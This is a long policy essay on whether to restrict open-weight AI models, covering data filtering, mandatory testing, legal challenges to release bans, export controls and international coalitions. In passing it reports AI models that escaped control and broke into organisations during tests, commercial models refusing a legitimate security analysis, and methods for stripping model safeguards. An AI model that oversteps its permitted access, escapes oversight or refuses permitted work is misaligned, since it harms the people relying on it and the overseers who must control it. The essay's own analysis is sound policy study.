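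The researchers, from AE Studio and Anthropic, tried this on an 800-million-parameter model with blocks for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting a subject's blocks made the model nearly as bad at that subject as one that had never trained on it, and barely changed its general performance. The removal also held up well when they retrained the model on dangerous material. An older method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, failed this test because it had only suppressed the knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes the same weakness in safeguards that developers add after the main training.

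A developer could therefore host the full model for vetted virologists and publish a version without the virology blocks. This is probably the best answer yet to the objection about retraining.

The method is still a long way from being usable on a model like Kimi K3. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, and K3 has 560 times as many. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how much they would help someone make a weapon. They also report removal relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and larger models still perform better than smaller ones on the removed subject. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP loses its virology blocks and drops to the level that an ordinary model reaches a tenth of the way through training. It would still know as much virology as a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, about three times the compute used to train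 GPT-3.

### Anthropic's call for mandatory tests

Voluntary testing misses developers who decline to take part. In a post for Anthropic on July 27, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, wherever they come from. Testers would check for hacking ability, help with biological attacks and poor alignment. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry out the attacks he fears.

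Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and that risk hardly depends on whether model weights are public. So he also wants to keep advanced chips out of China and stop companies from distilling American models on an industrial scale.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #179 Part 2* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in Washington he was open to mandatory tests before deployment, though the "right version matters a lot".

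Amodei doesn't explain what should happen to a model that fails. A tester might pass a model as a hosted service but fail it as a download, since only a host can filter requests and cut off attackers. GLM-5.3 would be an obvious candidate for this split result. Mandatory testing could therefore keep the strongest open models from being released for download, even though Anthropic opposes a ban. Developers could still release an open model if it passed, whereas Aguirre's killswitch rule excludes every open model in RT-3.

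A mistaken pass is also much worse for an open model, since nobody can take it back. Suppose testers examine 30 dangerous models over several years and wrongly pass 2% of such models. The chance of at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

This is the best argument for a rule that errs towards refusal.

Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that even the Chinese Communist Party would need to agree. Testing therefore needs an international agreement, as MIRI's plan does, but it would require countries to give up far less. Amodei thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too.

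### The letter against restrictions

A large part of the industry wants governments to leave open release mostly alone. On July 24, while the White House was considering restrictions on Chinese models, 25 companies and organisations signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined that weekend. Microsoft, which hosts a copy, counted more than 270 signatories by August 3, but Anthropic did not sign.

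The signatories argue that open models lower prices, let organisations adapt AI to their own needs, and keep customers from depending on a single provider. Amodei agrees with most of this. The signatories also concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. This is the weakest part of their case, because thousands of people may have copies of a model by the time anyone demonstrates that it causes harm.

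Their argument about research is better. When many people can examine a model, they find its flaws and develop safeguards. Thinking Machines gives two good examples of discoveries that researchers could make because they had the weights. One is that a model's tendency to refuse can depend on a single direction in its internal activity, and the other is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

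Advocates of restriction can reply that such discoveries also teach people how to remove safeguards, and that the developer can't repair the copies already in circulation. Open-source software is usually defended on the grounds that many people will spot the mistakes, but Mowshowitz objects that this mostly doesn't apply to weights. Nobody can read and fix a few trillion numbers the way a programmer can fix a faulty line of code. Researchers could also study the strongest models on the developers' premises and use small open models for much of their other work. However, vetting would exclude some outsiders with good ideas, and companies might not welcome researchers who embarrass them.

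On security, the letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The attack on Hugging Face that month supports their argument. Commercial closed models refused on security grounds to help the company analyse the attack logs, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia then founded the Open Secure AI Alliance with more than 25 other companies to promote open models for defence.

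Still, the closed companies could have avoided these refusals to a legitimate customer by giving vetted defenders fuller access. The larger disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more when everybody has the same model. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* argues that attackers generally do. Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, adds that the United States already has excellent virologists and security experts, so giving everyone an AI expert mainly helps criminals and hostile states catch up. That argument is convincing for weapons but less so for hacking, because most hospitals and small firms have no such experts.

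OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face during internal tests for which the company had removed their guardrails. The programmer antirez concludes that the first serious AI disaster will probably begin inside a closed laboratory, and that open models are the mildest of the risks. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into three organisations, in incidents going back to April. These cases are strong evidence that closed weights don't keep a model under control. But Altman said OpenAI had deactivated the model responsible, which the publisher of an open model could not do.

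Almost everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, and *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open models. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder but also rents out the computers on which customers run open models. The venture capital firms that signed the letter have invested in start-ups that can't afford to train their own models. Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models, and Mowshowitz thinks they signed because they had nothing to lose by it. Anthropic also sells closed models, and it was preparing to go public when the letter came out. It would benefit from a test that keeps rival open models off the market and from a crackdown on distillation, which the letter's signatories defend as a normal technique.

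### Who would hold the power

Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai made the main political argument against closure well before this dispute. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can guarantee will never cause harm. Howard argues that regulators who demand such a guarantee will end up keeping the model from the public and allowing only a restricted service. People inside the company would still have the full model, and they could use it to build the next one faster than anybody outside. Anyone who craves power would then try to buy, steal or take over the few organisations with full access. The licensing board could itself become the most powerful group in the world.

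Others have since made similar arguments. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which people can't inspect or control the services they use. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) thinks that an institution that controls access to a technology starts to see itself as the technology's governor, however good its intentions. A temporary concentration of power may also be hard to reverse. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares such a concentration to violent revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule.

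Advocates of restriction reply that unchecked development concentrates power even more. *Keep the Future Human* argues that machines able to replace whole groups of people would give their power to whichever company or government controlled them, or keep it if nobody did. Mowshowitz adds that if dangerous open models spread, governments will probably turn to mass surveillance, and that withholding the models would leave people freer.

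Howard's argument applies best to rules that let a few companies keep advancing while everyone else uses their services. ControlAI's licences come close to this. The argument applies much less to MIRI's cap, which would also stop the leading companies from training better models, though they would keep the strong ones they already have. The drawback of the cap is that two governments would decide what everyone may train.

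Howard would regulate how people use AI and leave development free, on the grounds that a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. The Hugging Face attack is a serious problem for this view because OpenAI was only testing its models, so a rule on using AI in hospitals or power stations would not have stopped them. Howard's proposal would still be a useful addition to other rules. He suggests securing the equipment an attacker would need, such as machines that print DNA, which would help against both open and closed models.

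A possible compromise is to open companies' decisions to scrutiny while keeping the weights closed. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* proposes that the public should know what the newest systems can do, and that scientists should be able to study them and criticise their safety cases, without terrorists getting the weights. This would put real pressure on a company that wanted to abuse its position, but the company could still take away anyone's access to its models.

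### How much time a lead gives

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is less worried about open models because the best closed ones are about six months ahead. If the closed models are aligned and an open model turns out to be dangerous, the closed ones will have had that time to warn people and prepare defences. Defenders should still have the stronger AI after that. He advises waiting for a first attack before acting, but not in the case of superintelligence, which he expects to hide its plans until it is ready.

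The argument works fairly well for hacking, because a company can use a new model to find flaws before attackers have anything similar. But defenders had only about four months with Claude Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out, and they need enough time to install fixes as well as find the flaws.

The lead is also only as useful as the closed models are trustworthy. Alexander states this condition explicitly, and the escapes from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest the companies haven't met it. OpenAI took several days to notice that its models had escaped.

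*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) records that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If those companies paused for six months while open developers continued at the same rate, their lead would disappear. Combining a slowdown with open release would therefore require open developers to slow down too.

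Biology is where the argument fails most clearly. A lead protects people only if it is longer than the time they need to prepare. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a virus able to cause a pandemic, using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. If the defence takes two years and the lead is six months, people are exposed for

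$$24 - 6 = 18\ \text{months}$$

The Center for AI Safety makes the same point about vaccines, which AI may help design but still take a long time to reach people. Governments could shorten the gap by starting on general defences now, including Howard's controls on DNA printers. These defences don't require knowing which virus will come, but Howard admits that securing the machines would be a big job.

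### Can a test cover later changes?

The choice between testing and a closed tier depends mostly on whether a test before release can put a limit on what people later make the model do. Let $c(b,t)$ be the level of danger that someone can get out of a model with budget $b$ and the methods known at time $t$. Testers measure it with their own budget $b_0$ on the day of the test, $t_0$. If $d$ is the highest level that society can accept, a careful regulator would approve the release only if

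$$c(b_0,t_0) + m < d$$

where $m$ is a margin for everything people may do to the model afterwards. Supporters of testing think that researchers can estimate the margin, or shrink it by removing dangerous knowledge. Mowshowitz thinks nothing can make open frontier models safe. Aguirre points out that removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200, but testers can allow for that by removing the safeguards themselves. A new way of drawing out hidden abilities, like the one behind the s1 model, is much harder to allow for.

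MIRI's plan would make the margin easier to estimate, because its limits on post-training would restrict the budget and its limits on research would slow the improvement in methods. Test results would therefore be more reliable under MIRI's restrictions, so governments might sensibly combine testing with them.

Researchers could learn a lot about how large the margin should be by retesting old models. A team in a secure facility could repeat OpenAI's 2025 biology test of gpt-oss-120b with newer methods and stronger teacher models, and do the same for several dozen other models. If none proved much more dangerous than the original testers had estimated, a regulator could choose a margin with some confidence. If even two or three far exceeded the estimates, the case for a closed tier would be much stronger. The largest underestimate matters more than the average one, because attackers can choose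 which model to use.

Filtering needs a harder trial too. According to the University of Oxford, *Deep Ignorance* co-author Stephen Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. That holds only for the modest attacks in the study. A better trial would use a model close to the frontier, give the attackers around 10^22 FLOP, and let the model search the internet. Researchers would also need to know whether a very capable model can work out missing knowledge. They could test this safely by leaving a harmless but difficult branch of chemistry out of the model's training and setting it problems in that field.

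The answer may differ between subjects. If filtering passed these trials in biology, a regulator could reasonably approve an open model that lacks knowledge of virology. Approving one that programs as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro would be harder, since programming skill also helps with hacking.

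## Whether a ban on release would hold in court and across borders

A government that decided no test was good enough could ban the release of strong open models outright. It would then have to defend the ban in its own courts and would still have no authority over developers abroad.

### One publisher is enough

If every country but one banned the release of strong general-purpose models, a company in the remaining country could still put one online, and people everywhere could download it. Governments can block a foreign hosted service fairly well, but one person who gets a model file past the block can copy it for everybody else in the country.

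A ban on release is therefore only as good as its least willing government. If ten countries had developers able to publish a strong model, and each had an independent 90% chance of enforcing a ban, the chance that all ten did so would be

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

A ban by the United States alone would work poorly because the strongest open models are Chinese. It would stop releases like gpt-oss-120b and the start-up Reflection AI's October 2026 model, Beam, but Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 would stay online. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that downloadable weights could make a ban on Chinese models nearly impossible to enforce.

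Law-abiding companies would still obey a ban on using Chinese models, and they would lose useful tools by doing so. Hugging Face, for example, was the victim of the July attack and investigated it with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model that worked through more than 17,000 logged events. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, quotes the company as saying that this took hours instead of the usual days.

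A national ban would achieve more if American developers were about to release a better model than the Chinese ones. That looks unlikely for now, since Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, trails the frontier by nearly twice as many days as K3.1 Pro does.

### Are weights speech?

An American developer would probably challenge a ban under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not the weights. Scher also worked on MIRI's treaty, and the paper favours restrictions, though it presents the objections fairly.

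Mark and Scher's main precedent is a 1990s case in which the government required a researcher named Bernstein to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. The courts sided with Bernstein because programmers use source code to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher read the appeal court's opinion as denying protection to object code, the version that a computer runs, because it instructs a machine rather than a person. They think weights are more like object code, since nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. Training code, by contrast, is text that engineers read, and some of it comes straight from graduate courses.

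The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech. Critics also argue that a language model's whole function is to produce language, so a judge can't separate what it does from what it expresses. Researchers do study weights and publish what they find, such as the single direction behind a model's refusals. A court could accept all of this and still treat a file of weights as mainly a tool. That outcome seems more likely, but Congress shouldn't rely on it.

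The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda. If model weights are speech, an American who wants to keep a copy of K3 could use that precedent to challenge the Sanders-Casar act's ban on possession, even if K3's Chinese developer, Moonshot, has no First Amendment rights of its own.

### Licences and prior restraint

A prior restraint stops someone from publishing, rather than penalizing them afterwards. American courts nearly always reject prior restraints. To justify one on national security grounds, the government must show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but the order failed when a newspaper printed a letter on the subject and the government dropped the case.

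Opponents of licensing argue that it is also a prior restraint, because nobody may publish until an official agrees. A federal trial court accepted this argument about Bernstein's encryption program. Mark and Scher reply that courts allow licences with four safeguards: the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. A rule that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech, regardless of its content, doesn't need these safeguards.

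ControlAI and Aguirre would both make the developer prove that a model is safe, which is hard to reconcile with a duty on the regulator to justify a refusal. If a court treated weights as protected speech, the regulator might have to prove that the model is dangerous instead. For a model as poorly measured as Kimi K3, that could change the decision from refusing release to allowing it. Aguirre's liability rules are easier to defend on this point because they apply after the harm.

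MIRI's training cap should also be fairly safe from legal challenge, since it limits computation rather than publication. The rest of its agreement is more vulnerable. Inspectors could refuse a training run for reasons the text doesn't list, which leaves the standard unclear. Its ban on publishing some research would be a prior restraint of the kind that courts almost never allow. Mark and Scher concede that a scheme for classifying AI research might survive only if the government could convince a judge that misaligned AI is an immediate and irreparable danger.

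Testing a model's behaviour raises a further problem because a language model's output is text. A tester who checks whether it gives instructions for a biological weapon is judging content. Mark and Scher admit that a court might see it that way. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule.

The best precedent for the government is a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching law and conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government didn't have to show that the groups were planning an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think that help with biological weapons would fit this precedent well, but that loss of control might be too abstract for some courts. The plans are motivated mostly by fear of superintelligence, but a ban would be easier to defend in court as a way to prevent misuse.

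### Export law and emergency powers

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first American export controls on model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule excluded all published weights, because officials judged that the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks at the time. It also excluded any closed model weaker than the best open one, because an adversary could download the open model instead. Each better open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

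The threshold alone would have exempted Kimi K3, which probably took between a tenth and a fifth of that computation to train. The rule never had much effect, because in May 2025 the Trump administration began to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it.

Older law has a similar gap. Harvard Law Review notes that the general export regulations don't cover software that is already widely available. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners in a declared emergency, has a parallel exception for "informational materials." Sanctions under the act could stop American companies from doing business with Moonshot, but someone who downloads a free copy of K3 would have a good argument that the exception applies.

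Officials have more room to act while weights are still private. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It is doubtful that giving someone access to a hosted model counts as an export. The department withdrew the requirement on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

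A similar letter might delay an American company that was about to publish a model. The company could answer that posting the weights publicly takes them outside the regulations. The government would need a law authorising a standing system of permits. Just Security expects courts to immediately stop any attempt to impose one without such a law, and Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to legislate.

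### What Washington did in 2026

In 2025, the Trump administration considered four ways to discourage the use of Chinese open models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials discussed putting the developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, issuing a security advisory, making American hosts liable for breaches, and using powers meant to protect supply chains. Colleagues who didn't want regulation to slow innovation blocked all four.

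Kimi K3 revived these proposals in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be options, and Uren thought some listings seemed certain. But in mid-October, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had listed no one over the distillation allegations. Congress was instead considering limits on what the government itself may use.

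| Measure | Latest reported status | Whom it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation of the open-model developers | not adopted by mid-October | companies that supply the developers |
| Liability for American hosts | considered in 2025, not adopted | American companies that run Chinese models |
| China FIREWALL Act | introduced October 1 | federal agencies, and companies that sell them software built on Chinese models |
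| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | proposed, not law in October | the Defense Department, including its use of models derived from Chinese ones |
| Rule on remote access to chips | in force since November | Chinese companies that use American chips in overseas data centres |

None of these measures would make it illegal for a private person to download Kimi K3. Even an Entity List designation mainly controls what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it.

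The only measure in the table that has taken effect concerns hardware. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. On November 24 the Commerce Department put an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore on the Entity List, but *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the reason was suspected diversion of chips, not Alibaba's open models.

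In June President Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess American frontier models before release. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the change of policy. The review is officially voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of new models.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a general release. Companies have a strong reason to cooperate after watching a competitor lose its products for 18 days.

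The administration finished the framework for these reviews in early August but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. That wording leaves open whether officials might ask an American developer to delay an open release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the framework was still secret and that it was unclear which models it covered. The framework does nothing about Moonshot, which doesn't need the American government's goodwill.

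Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model to pass safety tests before anyone can sell it in the United States. That would be a better rule for cloud companies than a ban based on nationality, but people can download the weights without access to the American market.

### Could a partial coalition work?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement to halt superintelligence can work before every country joins. Most advanced chips depend on ASML and TSMC, on American designs, and on memory from three Korean and American companies. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, no outside country could realistically make comparable chips. Members would refuse to sell chips or rent computing power to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out.

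Members could also offer outsiders supervised computing power for safe uses in return for joining. A country that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks on the project, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. MIRI admits that outsiders could keep improving their algorithms until the coalition's advantage in hardware no longer mattered, but expects that a country with few chips would need many years to do this.

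This argument is convincing for large training runs, provided that China joins, but much weaker for published weights. The team recognises that a country outside the coalition might develop a model more capable than any available inside it, which would make inference more dangerous. The team's main commercial answer is to ban imports of AI services from such countries. Customs rules and payment controls can stop a company from selling access to a model, but they can do little to stop people from downloading free weights.

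The conditional agreements that Leahy and Alfour propose bind no country until a critical mass has joined, which deals well with the fear of accepting restrictions alone. An agreement on chips could take effect with half a dozen countries, but one on releasing models would have to include every country with a capable developer, and companies could keep releasing models while governments waited for the last country to join.

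Even a government that joins may not enforce the rules. A critique of *A Narrow Path* from the Apart Research competition notes that ControlAI's plan relies on national regulators with real independence from politicians. China's regulators lack that independence, because they answer to the Communist Party and come under pressure from local officials and favoured companies. When Beijing tried to reduce air pollution in the 2010s, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. A province might protect a prized AI laboratory in the same way.

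The critique recommends aiming for competence and outside verification instead of independence, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside bodies under Party control. That seems like the right approach to secret training, but it may not be enough if China becomes self-sufficient in chips, because the government itself would then have less to lose by breaking the agreement.

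Independence matters much less for open release, because a company can't publish weights in secret. If the Chinese government wanted Moonshot to stop, a regulator under political control could probably stop it faster than an independent one. Uren cites reports that in July Beijing was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and doubts that it will tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long. Such controls would reduce the supply of strong open models more than anything the United States could do alone. But they would depend on Beijing's judgement of its own interests, which could change.

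### Stopping training and stopping publication

A coalition has far more time to stop a training run than to stop a release. Suppose a country outside the coalition has 1,000 H100s and wants to train a model the size of Kimi K3, using 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. At half speed, this takes

$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{25}}{1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} = 3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 11\ \text{months}$$

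If the country already has K3's weights, it can send all 1.5 terabytes abroad over an ordinary gigabit connection in

$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{12} \times 8}{10^{9}} = 12{,}000\ \text{seconds} \approx 3.3\ \text{hours}$$

During those eleven months the coalition could trace the chips, impose sanctions, or disable the data centre. To prevent the upload, the coalition would have to know about it in advance.

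Events in November 2026 showed a mild version of this difference. Z.ai missed its target date for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new chip rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power. These details come from unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), but they fit what one would expect from a chip shortage.

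That same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. So the restrictions delayed Z.ai's next big training run but didn't stop it from improving and releasing its existing model. If China joined a coalition, governments could probably prevent big training runs rather than just delay them. Any country outside the coalition could still publish the strongest weights it held when the agreement began, and any improvements it could make with a few chips.

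That failure may be acceptable to someone who mainly fears superintelligence, as long as existing models are too weak to build one. It is much worse for someone who fears biological weapons, because the coalition could not take back a dangerous model once a holdout had published it. An employee or a thief with a copy of a closed model could also publish it from any country, so members would have to guard the strong models their own companies keep private.
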